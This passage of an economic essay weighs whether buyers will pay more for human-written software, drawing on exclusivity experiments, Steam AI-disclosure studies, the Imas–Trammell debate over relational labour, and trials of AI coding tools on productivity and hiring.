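The largest premiums in experiments with real money come from exclusivity. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) assume that people enjoy owning something more when others who want it more than they do cannot have it. In their model, a person bids the object's value to her plus a fraction of how much more the keenest excluded person values it. If a shirt is worth $4 to her, she expects the keenest excluded person to value it at $7, and the fraction is one half, she bids $5.50.

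In the first experiment, 118 people earned $15 each and could spend it on a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. Everyone wrote down the most they would pay, and a random draw then set the price, so nobody gained by understating their maximum. In some sessions, a die roll first barred a few people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some could not, although the shirt was the same and there were enough for everyone still allowed to buy.

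In a second experiment, with 274 people, the researchers auctioned one shirt in each group. Barring people at random from bidding raised the average bid by $0.78, although having fewer rivals would normally lower bids. In simulations based on these bids, the seller's expected revenue from a group of six was $4.14 with two people barred and $3.03 with none. The effect was much weaker when the researchers instead barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. This fits the theory, because nobody keen on the shirt had been excluded.

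Neither experiment varied who made the shirt, so the doubling measures the value of having what others cannot get, even when the item is an ordinary printed T-shirt. This premium also requires a seller who controls supply. Imas and Madarász show that a seller gains nothing by excluding people who can buy a perfect substitute elsewhere for the same price. A software company can restrict access, as some do with invitation-only launches, but any premium then comes from its control of the invitations, not from how its developers wrote the code.

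Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether the value of exclusivity depends on whether a human or AI made the work. People bid on physical art prints, and the researchers varied how they described AI's involvement and whether there was one copy or many. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by 21%. He attributes the difference to people thinking that AI work can always be reproduced, however many copies exist. The table applies these percentages to two prints, each with an invented price of $10 when there are many copies.

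| | One of many copies | The only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made print | $10.00 | $14.40 |
| AI-generated print | $10.00 | $12.10 |

In this example, the human-made print sells for 19% more than the AI print when each is the only copy, and for the same price when each is one of many. The published percentages do not show whether the two kinds of print started at the same price, and Imas's essay gives no sample size. But if the premium comes from exclusivity, software would have difficulty earning it, because nearly every program exists in as many copies as there are customers and another copy costs almost nothing.

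#### Sales in real marketplaces

CGTrader, an online marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use, began accepting AI-generated models in about 2025. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* that from June 2025 to May 2026, one in six uploaded models was AI-generated, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average sale of an AI-generated model therefore brought in about 42% as much as the average sale of a human-made one.

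This gap partly, and perhaps entirely, reflects quality. CGTrader's chief executive said buyers wanted very good 3D models and that people still made better ones. Of its customers, 20% had tried an AI-generated model and found it inadequate, and 5% had tried one that worked well. To the extent that quality explains the gap, it would close as AI improved, unlike a premium for human craft. A 3D model is also more like code than a painting is, because the buyer builds something else with it and the final audience never learns where it came from.

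By contrast, buyers gravitated towards AI images in a marketplace that let them compete with images made by people, according to Rogelberg's account of Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). Collectors also pay for AI art when the object is unique and has a named creator. Christie's first auction of AI art brought in $728,784 in early 2025. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes one lot, a picture by an AI model that a group of British painters had copied by hand onto linen.

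### Video games that disclose AI use

Video games are the best available test for software, because they are programs that people buy for themselves and many carry a notice about AI. Valve, which runs Steam, the main online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. About 20% of the games released on Steam in 2025 carried the notice, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026). Developers report their own use and Valve enforces the rule loosely, so the share of games that used generative AI is probably higher.

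Game Oracle's *AI in Games* is the most direct attempt to estimate lost sales. Steam does not publish sales, so the analysts counted the reviews that paid games released from January to October 2025 received in their first month. Games with the AI notice had only slightly fewer reviews than games without it, but about 53% fewer after the analysts controlled for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game. The gap was larger for more successful developers, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam*.

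The penalty depends heavily on the controls, which raise it from slight to 53%. Game Oracle calculates that a hidden factor could explain away the penalty only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. That is a demanding condition, but a small budget might meet it, because a studio short of money has more reason to generate its artwork and less to spend on advertising. The controls for publisher and experience capture a studio's finances only roughly.

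*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analyzed 508,192 English-language reviews of two groups of games: those that disclosed generative AI and those that used procedural generation, in which designers write rules that build levels or worlds automatically, as games have done since the 1980s. Players recommended the generative AI games less often and wrote about them more negatively. In 600 reviews that mentioned AI, players took it as a sign that the developer had put little into the game.

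Procedural generation once had a similar reputation. When *No Man's Sky* appeared in 2016 with 18 quintillion generated planets, players called them empty, and "procedural generation" became an insult. The developers restored the game's standing through years of further work. This suggests that players will accept machine-made content if they can see that people worked hard on the rest of the game.

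The AI games also cost less on average ($10.23 against $14.70 among paid games), and their reviewers had typically played for less time (148 minutes against 370), so some of them may simply be worse games. A smaller study, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026), compared games with and without the notice in the same categories and looked for AI-related complaints in negative reviews. The rate was 22.3% for games with the notice and 17.2% for the others, but the margin of error on the difference includes zero. The list of complaints also included words such as "lazy", which players used about games long before AI.

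None of these results concerns code. Steam's rules exempt tools that only make development more efficient, including coding assistants, so a game with human-made art could carry no AI notice even if an agent wrote much of its code. Zimmer (2026) reports in *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers* that Valve revised the wording of its requirements early in 2026. In a survey of about 3,800 committed Steam fans in summer 2026, 56% wanted developers to disclose coding helpers, according to Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games*. The fans surveyed accepted AI more readily for technical or repetitive work than as a replacement for human creativity. The survey did not test whether they would pay more for a game that people had coded by hand.

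Phone apps give some indirect evidence. Rogelberg reports that Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis estimated that coding agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, but the number with more than ten reviews fell. Zhang suggests that less experienced people may be building worse apps, or that users may value things that people put effort into. App stores do not identify who wrote an app's code, so users can rarely act on that preference unless an app looks machine-made. Zhang's results are not causal, and the first explanation does not involve a craft premium.

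### Why buyers rarely see who wrote the code

No study appears to have measured whether buyers will pay more for hand-written code than for AI-written code that works equally well. A realistic experiment would be hard to design because customers of most software receive a finished program or web page and never see the code. Even the company that owns the code may not know who wrote which part after developers and AI agents have revised each other's work.

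Customers have to trust a seller who advertises hand-written code, and the economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why markets can fail when buyers cannot check what they are buying. Suppose customers would pay $1,200 for a hand-written feature and $1,000 for an AI-written one, and half the sellers who claim to write by hand are lying. A customer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $1,100. If writing the feature by hand costs $1,150, the honest sellers stop offering it, and customers learn to ignore the claim. A trusted certificate could prevent this, but the certifier would practically have to watch the developer work.

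The premium would also have to cover the extra time that work takes without AI tools. Demirer and colleagues estimate a 30% gain in releases from these tools, so a developer who refuses them would have to charge about 30% more to earn as much per hour as one who uses them. If agents let her competitors finish a project in a quarter of the time, she would have to charge four times their price. The 19% premium in the art print example would not be enough in either case.

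### Projects that refuse AI-written code, and people who sell the handmade kind

Some open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve, have banned or restricted AI-written contributions. The council that runs Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted for a ban in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The following month NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a rule that AI-generated code is presumed to be legally tainted and needs written approval before anyone adds it. In 2025 QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, began to decline AI-generated code because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and few can be certain they have that right for a model's output.

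Such rules are also meant to save volunteers' time. Anyone can now produce a plausible change in minutes, while a maintainer may need an hour to discover that it is wrong. Reviewing a newcomer's work can also help train a future maintainer, but reviewing an agent's output does not. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, instead accept help from AI if a named person takes responsibility for the result.

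These projects care where code comes from, but they give their software away, so their rules don't show what buyers would pay for human-written code. A ban on AI-written code does not raise contributors' pay either, since many are volunteers and the rest work for companies that may use AI for everything else.

Programmers who promote handmade software mostly sell something other than the absence of AI. In 2014 Casey Muratori began *Handmade Hero*, a series of live broadcasts in which he wrote a complete game from scratch, and he took pre-orders for the game together with its source code. The community that formed around this idea believed that programmers should understand everything in their programs, and that the programs would then run faster. This was years before coding agents existed. "Handmade" meant avoiding large ready-made components, and customers were paying partly for lessons.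 Some independent game developers now appeal to buyers more directly by putting a "No Gen AI" seal on their store pages. Comparing sales of these games with sales of similar games without the seal could help show whether buyers value it, but studios that adopt it probably also differ in the effort they put into everything else.

### Buyers who may care about authorship

Security is the most plausible exception among business customers. A bank or a defence ministry may want to know where each part of a program came from, because nobody there can check every line. It needs confidence that the code is safe, and human authorship is one imperfect sign of that. If agents came to write code with fewer faults than people do, the same customer would have reason to insist on code written by agents.

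A customer who wants someone to be liable for failures is buying a promise to pay, which a supplier can make about code from any source. The price of that promise depends on how reliable the code is and whether the supplier could pay for the damage. An insured company is better placed to make it than a freelancer who writes excellent code.

Copyright gives some firms a reason to keep people as authors, regardless of the code's quality. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material an AI generates from prompts alone is not protected. A company whose main asset is its source code might want people to write the most valuable parts, and an investor buying the company might ask for proof that they did. Firms that run their software on their own servers have less need for this protection, because competitors never see the code. Even a firm with a strong motive may not need people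 to write code from scratch, because copyright requires human creative choices, and a developer who substantially rewrites and arranges an agent's draft may make enough of them.

In a few settings the code itself is the work of art. Members of the demoscene, a subculture that dates from the 1980s, compete to produce elaborate animations from programs as small as four kilobytes, and audiences admire the programmer's ingenuity as much as the animation. Many of them would see little point in an AI-written entry, just as they would in a chess engine winning a tournament for people. The premium for human work here is mostly reputation, since the prizes are small and hardly anyone buys the programs.

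## Spending data and the argument from human connection

Few buyers of software care who wrote it, but most people care who teaches their children or nurses them after an operation. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as AI makes other things cheap, households in rich countries will spend more of their money on work where they care who does it, and employment in that work will grow. His evidence is mainly records of what people buy as they get richer. These records cover whole economies, so they can show whether the preferences found in small experiments are strong enough to move large numbers of workers into such jobs.

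### From cheap goods to new jobs

Imas begins with commodities, products whose buyers do not care who made them. AI lowers the cost of making them, so their prices fall and households' real incomes rise. Richer households want a different mix of things, and Imas expects them to favour the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of what the buyer values. Workers then move to the sectors where spending grows, as Americans did when machines took over farming.

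How far this goes depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which people buy more of something when their income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. As a family gets richer, things with an income elasticity above 1 take a larger share of its budget, and things with an income elasticity below 1, such as food, take a smaller share.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers who each earn $1,000 a week. Each spends $600 on goods and $400 on services (lessons, care and meals out), so 60 people make goods and 40 provide services. Machines then double what each goods worker can make, and the price of goods halves. The old purchases now cost $700, which makes everyone about 43% richer. Assume for simplicity that nobody gives up services just because goods have become relatively cheaper. If services have an income elasticity of 1, spending on them rises to $571 a week and 57 people provide them.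 If the elasticity is 1.5, spending rises to $683 and 68 people provide them.

Of the 28 extra service workers, 17 come from the change in prices alone, which is the Baumol effect. The other 11 come from the income effect, which is people wanting a different mix of things once they are richer. Imas's argument relies mainly on the income effect.

Pay in this example stays at $1,000 a week because workers receive all the income and can change jobs freely, and that $1,000 now buys more. AI could break both conditions. If most of the income went to the owners of the machines, displaced workers could not afford lessons, and the owners might already have everything they wanted. Imas accepts that this could shrink an economy but thinks it unlikely. He expects the rich to keep spending because his experiments with exclusivity suggest that people want things others cannot have, and because people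 never stop comparing themselves with others.

### What the spending records show

The main statistical support comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They studied 39 countries since the Second World War, as workers moved from farms to factories and then into services, and built a model that separates the effect of rising incomes from that of changing prices. In the 2019 revision, they concluded that income effects account for over 75% of the shift, the figure Imas quotes. A year later, they put it at over 73%. In the abstract published in 2021, they wrote "the bulk" instead of giving a percentage.

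These percentages refer to the employment changes that the model predicts, which are only part of what happened. The model accounts for 29% of the variation in employment shares around each country's own average, about twice as much as two rival models do. Economists also disagree about the split between income and price effects. Timo Boppart's study of the United States found that incomes and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to his grouping farming with manufacturing and partly to his assumption that services become less sensitive to price as an economy grows.

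A bigger difficulty is that these data have no separate category for the relational sector. The main results divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, with income elasticities of 0.37, 0.83 and 1.20 for the average American household. Services include much that nobody buys for the human contact. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors, finance, insurance and real estate had the highest income elasticity.

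In countries that are already rich, higher incomes also do little to raise the share of spending that goes to services as a whole. For the Netherlands in 2000, Comin and colleagues estimate an income elasticity of 1.04. If Dutch incomes doubled and prices did not change, a 70% share of spending on services would rise only to about 72%. Imas could answer that spending might shift within services, for example from banking to care, but data on such broad categories cannot show whether it does.

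For finer categories, Imas uses the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was larger for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories are closer to what he means, but entertainment includes televisions as well as concerts, and parents pay university fees partly for the qualification.

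Hubmer (2023, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*) used data on all consumer spending and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. Economic growth should therefore raise labour's share of national income. In the United States that share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment replacing workers.

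Customers may buy a labour-intensive product without valuing contact with the people who make it. Hubmer's measure includes wages throughout the supply chain, so a developer's salary at a bank counts as much as a nurse's. Rising incomes may therefore have supported demand for developers for decades, even though no customer valued contact with them. If agents write the code, software will stop being labour-intensive and lose that support, whereas nursing will keep it for as long as patients want a human nurse.

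Imas's leading example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats. This shows that customers like a pleasant café, but it is harder to say how much the barista contributes to that.

### What Imas does not claim

Imas claims that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He expects that labour's share of national income may still shrink, because land, energy and computing power may also be scarce and take a larger part. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That number includes people in billing offices and hospital laundries, whom patients never meet, so it overstates how many jobs depend on human contact today.

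He also limits the argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change. This matters for software because much of the world's programming takes place in countries that sell it to richer ones. A programmer in Bangalore who writes code for an American insurer produces something close to a commodity. If American households spend what they save on childcare and restaurants, the new jobs will be in America.

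Imas works for a company that sells AI. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) lists him as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some observers worry that corporate backing distorts such research. A forecast of plentiful human work suits an AI company, but the spending data come from economists elsewhere, and Imas's own writing is not always reassuring. When he announced the DeepMind essay, he said that AI's impact would probably appear in wages before it appeared in employment.

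### Trammell's reply

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, had already argued the other side in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and he later restated his case in a comment on Imas's essay. He accepts that people will go on wanting some things from other people, and that this could in principle keep labour's share high. But he doubts that it will, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make.

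A formula close to one of his shows why invention matters so much. A person's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human service. *N* is the most satisfaction that the machine-made goods invented so far could ever give, however many of them a person owned. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit adds, which is e^(−K/N) for goods and e^(−L) for services. The table keeps human service fixed at 1, since the number of people is limited.

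| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Ceiling on satisfaction from goods (*N*) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

The formula can give opposite results from the same preference for human services. If machines make ten times as much of the same goods, people have more than they can use, and nearly all spending goes to human services. If inventors also raise the limit on what people can use by the same factor, people still want the goods, and labour's share almost disappears.

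Trammell thinks history resembles the last row. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still receive almost none of what people spend, because people now buy cars and phones. In his comment on Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on handmade things. Comparing rich and poor households at one date therefore cannot show what everyone will buy after another century of invention.

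Trammell also uses the example of Coca-Cola, whose maker can restrict its supply and has a famous brand. The original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because competitors kept inventing other drinks. By analogy, being human is a kind of brand, and few brands hold their share of spending against a growing range of alternatives. Forethought's essay concedes some exceptions, such as chess, where people spend more to watch humans than to watch computers, which play better.

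Time also limits demand. A concert takes up an evening, so people may skip even a free one if machines offer something far more enjoyable. Trammell observes that many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. The rich might also compete for status by owning productive companies instead of employing large staffs, and those who invest most will eventually hold most of the wealth.

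Trammell's conclusion is about labour's share of income, not the level of wages. He thinks that, on the simplest account, capable machines would raise wages even as labour's share fell, though he can also imagine wages falling to nothing. His forecast is therefore compatible with Restrepo's forecast that wages will level off while output keeps growing.

### Where they disagree, and what could settle it

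Imas replied that singers are the wrong comparison. In a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a doctor, who spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If machines did this work and patients would still pay more for a doctor to give the diagnosis and support them, medicine would belong to the relational sector. He also rejected the comparison with the distant past, because rich people in the Middle Ages could not choose between a craftsman and a good machine, while rich people today can and still spend heavily on personal service.

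Trammell answered that today's rich may choose people only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made things they would like better. The rich also spend only a small part of their money on themselves. In the interview, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, and that Meta uses its money to build data centres.

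The history of computing gives some support to both Imas and Trammell. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a quadrillionfold, yet the economist Chad Jones has found that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Imas would expect this of something that becomes abundant. But Patel noted that the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared since. More capable AI models had made the chip more useful, and Trammell's argument depends on inventions of this kind.

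Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the question and proposed surveys to collect some. Researchers would offer people several versions of the same service at different prices, with machines doing different parts of it. The choices would show how much people will pay to have a person do each task. But people may claim to value human work more than they do when they have to pay, as happened with the short story in Abel and Johnson's experiment. The surveys also cannot include products that nobody has invented yet.

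Researchers could test Trammell's point about invention more directly by using old household surveys to compare families with the same real income in, for instance, 1985 and 2025. If new products draw money away from human services, the 2025 families should buy fewer hours of teaching, care and personal service. If getting richer is what counts, as Imas argues, both groups should buy about the same number. The comparison would need to count hours because these services have become more expensive, so a family could spend more on them while receiving less. Researchers would also have to decide which services qualify, and Imas and Trammell disagree about that too.

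Driverless taxis provide another test. When rides with and without a driver are otherwise the same, at a similar price and speed, the difference in what passengers will pay for each measures the value of the driver's presence, which may be negative. Similar comparisons will become possible in therapy and tutoring as AI versions improve.

### What the argument predicts for developers

Imas and Trammell agree about software more than they appear to. Neither expects people to keep a large role in work that machines can do if buyers don't mind a machine doing it. Imas writes that monitoring AI systems and prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI) are transitional roles in the automated sector, and that the durable jobs will be in the relational sector. But monitoring and directing agents makes up much of the work that other optimists expect to become scarce and well paid. If Imas is right,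 any wage premium for that work will be temporary, and the long-term gains will go to nurses, teachers and personal trainers.

Income effects also do little to raise demand for human software work directly, because companies buy much of the software and do not come to prefer payroll software written by people as their profits rise. More spending on clinics and schools would increase demand for the software they use, but suppliers could meet that demand with agents.

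A developer might instead move into relational work, but Imas's argument explains the number of those jobs better than their pay. He answers the worry that not everyone can be an artist by saying that nobody needs to be Picasso, and that a product only has to feel as though someone made it for the buyer. If he is right, most people can do some of this work, which will tend to hold down its pay. Nursing and therapy pay more than many other relational jobs partly because they take years of training, and a developer would enter them as a beginner.

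In the interview, Imas recalled the American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940 although the technology to replace them already existed. They found other work, but at lower pay, and most were underemployed. The same could happen to a developer even if national employment stayed high. She might go from earning $130,000 a year in software to $60,000 in childcare. If half her spending goes on things whose prices AI has halved, the $60,000 buys what $80,000 used to, and she is still almost 40% worse off.

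### Software jobs in which the person may be part of the product

Some software jobs involve enough customer contact to be partly relational. Some companies place engineers with a client, for example, and a few call them forward-deployed engineers. Clients pay for someone who can find out how their business really operates and adapt the software to it, and they may also want a person they know and trust to be there when something goes wrong.

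A client may pay for a human engineer because no agent can do the work, or because the client values dealing with a person. Only the second reason is relational. Suppose a client pays $250,000 a year for an on-site engineer because no agent can get its warehouse system to work. An agent later learns to do it for $30,000. The client might still pay $60,000 more to have a person explain the decisions and reassure the managers. An engineer who did both jobs could then charge at most $90,000. She would also compete with consultants and account managers who never learned to code but may be just as good at reassuring people.

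High pay for client-facing engineers today would therefore not show that clients value the human contact. A better test would compare them with engineers of similar experience who never meet clients, and check whether the pay gap persists as agents improve at technical work. Totals for the whole occupation can't be used for this test because they combine the two groups. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed*, for example, cites figures from The Economist that show 7% more US software developers than three years earlier, but that total includes both.

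People who train staff to use software resemble teachers, whom Imas counts as relational workers. Each trainer can teach only so many people, so more customers mean more jobs, unlike in writing software, where any number of people can copy one program. But Trammell's point about time is a serious problem for trainers. A day's class for 20 employees who cost $50 an hour uses $8,000 of working time, and the trainer's fee might be $1,500. If an AI tutor could teach the same material in half the time, the employer would save $4,000 of working time, so it would prefer the tutor even if the trainer worked for nothing. People may also need less training to use software that understands ordinary language.

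A few programmers sell human connection more directly, as Casey Muratori did with his *Handmade Hero* broadcasts. Viewers who like watching a particular person program are buying something an agent cannot supply. But one broadcast can reach every interested viewer, so a small number of popular programmers are likely to earn most of the money. Trammell makes the same point about entertainers, whose high earnings could sustain labour's share of income while typical workers' pay fell behind the rest of the economy.

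Customers also want someone to be accountable for failures. Imas told Patel that lawyers will stay in demand even where clients don't value human contact, partly because someone has to take responsibility for the work and because licensing rules require a person. Trammell called such rules transitional, since institutions that AI runs more efficiently will probably outcompete the others. A 30-year transition would still protect a lawyer for most of a career. Few developers need a licence, so most lack this protection.

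An approver's value also depends on her ability to judge what she approves. In a footnote, Trammell considers whether people could keep jobs by adding one trivial step to a machine-made product, such as a single stitch in a sweater, and doubts that buyers would see much human touch in the result. If agents wrote and tested a program that its human approver could no longer check, her signature would add about as little value as that stitch, unless the law required it.

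## Experiments and firm-level studies of AI coding tools

Randomised trials assign AI tools to developers or tasks by chance, so a difference in the results probably comes from the tool. These trials can show how much AI speeds up programming and whether beginners or experts gain more. Studies of firms that adopt the tools show whom employers then hire, which the trials cannot show.

### Early trials of code completion and chat

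In the best-known early experiment, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that most software work is very different from this task, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reviews the early trials and notes that junior developers reported the larger gains. It also describes a later trial with an average speedup of 21%, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

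*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three larger experiments inside companies, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers got a code-completion assistant. With the assistant, developers completed 26% more tasks (confidence interval about 6% to 46%). Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

A count of finished tasks can mislead, because developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces. Measured gains also vary by setting. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of productivity from 2022 to 2025 and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, which would put a typical developer with AI ahead of about 63% of those without it. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source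 projects, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero. Studies with less risk of bias also tended to find smaller gains.

Maier and colleagues found that the pooled estimate stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. That conclusion is too strong for 2026, because the studies end in 2025 and tested Copilot more often than any other tool.

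### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Because the researchers fixed the list before assigning tasks, developers could not appear more productive by splitting tasks up.

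In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut. The developers already knew their projects well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The researchers warn that the slowdown may not apply to other settings or later models.

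METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each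 task had taken.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back from the experiment were mostly of that kind, the true average speedup was higher.

Developers' own estimates are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents' retrospective estimate for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, was 1.3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the trial participants' estimates had been. Most experienced developers are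 probably faster with AI now, but no trial has established by how much.

### From more code to more finished software

Agents raise the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer and colleagues matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Saved changes to code rose by 40% with code completion, by 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan attributes the gap to people still having to review changes and launch the product.

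Company data show a similar increase midway through this process. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes a study of Cursor's users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, in which companies accepted 39% more changes into their programs after Cursor made its agent the default. Cursor, which sells the agent, published the summary. A count of accepted changes also has the same weakness as a count of tasks.

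Some individuals now produce far more with AI than anyone could without it. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, without AI, each accepted change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

### Novices, experts and the premium on expertise

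A tool that helps novices most can reduce the extra pay experts receive. Suppose an expert finishes ten routine tasks a week and a novice finishes five. An employer that can use either will pay the expert up to twice as much. If AI raises the novice's output to eight and the expert's to 12, the expert is worth only 1.5 times as much as the novice, although both produce more. This reasoning applies only to tasks that both can do. If only the expert can judge whether a change to a payments system is safe, the expert keeps the extra pay for that judgment.

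An employer may not want more novices just because AI helps each one do more. If the firm has 80 routine tasks a week, it needs 16 novices without AI and ten with it. If AI also does 20 of the tasks by itself, the firm needs only seven or eight. To keep all 16 busy, it would have to find 68 more tasks a week, either by producing more software or by giving novices work that experts used to do.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model three effects of AI on demand for junior workers. Automation removes some junior tasks, higher productivity reduces the labour needed for the rest, and juniors may take over some senior work as they become more capable. In the model, only the last effect raises demand for juniors. They found that at firms adopting AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior job postings, but senior tasks did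 not measurably move into junior jobs.

Whether novices gain most is also less certain than it used to be. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between studies of students, experienced developers and mixed groups, though they had few studies to compare. Code completion gives beginners syntax that experts already know, but an agent needs clear instructions, which experts may be better at giving. In Sarkar's data, more experienced developers were more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote any code, but the difference was small, at 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code, though that doesn't necessarily mean they produced better software.

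Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, have registered a more direct test at a company's offices in India. Programmers will spend a day on 14 tasks so that the researchers can measure how AI changes the relative value of accumulated knowledge and general cognitive traits. The same AI models will also attempt every task alone, so that the researchers can measure how much each programmer adds. That amount limits what an employer would pay her.

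Novices who rely on AI may also learn less. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies with 1,069 students and found no clear effect of AI on exam results. The result depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam, so some of the apparent learning may disappear when students no longer have the tool.

### How Raymond and Dillon measured the effect on hiring

Firms that buy AI tools early differ from other firms, and economists cannot assign the tools at random. Raymond and Dillon found a substitute for randomisation in the way large companies buy software. Programmers at these companies cannot install a new tool until legal, security and purchasing staff approve it. All 5,414 firms in the study already paid for GitHub's service for storing and reviewing code, and they reviewed that contract on a fixed schedule, usually once a year. These contract reviews already brought the necessary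 staff together, so they were a convenient time to consider Copilot as well.

GitHub began selling the enterprise version of Copilot in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon used each firm's next review date as GitHub had recorded it in December 2022. Some firms had their review early in 2023 and others months later, for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers could compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for one. They tracked employment from January 2021 to June 2025 in records that the data company Revelio Labs compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

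The reviews increased Copilot purchases. In an ordinary month, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it, and the share jumped in the month of the review. After a year, firms that had reached their review were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but the results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon controlled for size and industry. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and the 2023 reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, so ordinary budget cycles are unlikely to explain the results.

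#### The 7.6% and 29% estimates

A year after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms that had not yet had one. This reduced-form estimate averages over all firms that had a review, whether or not they bought Copilot.

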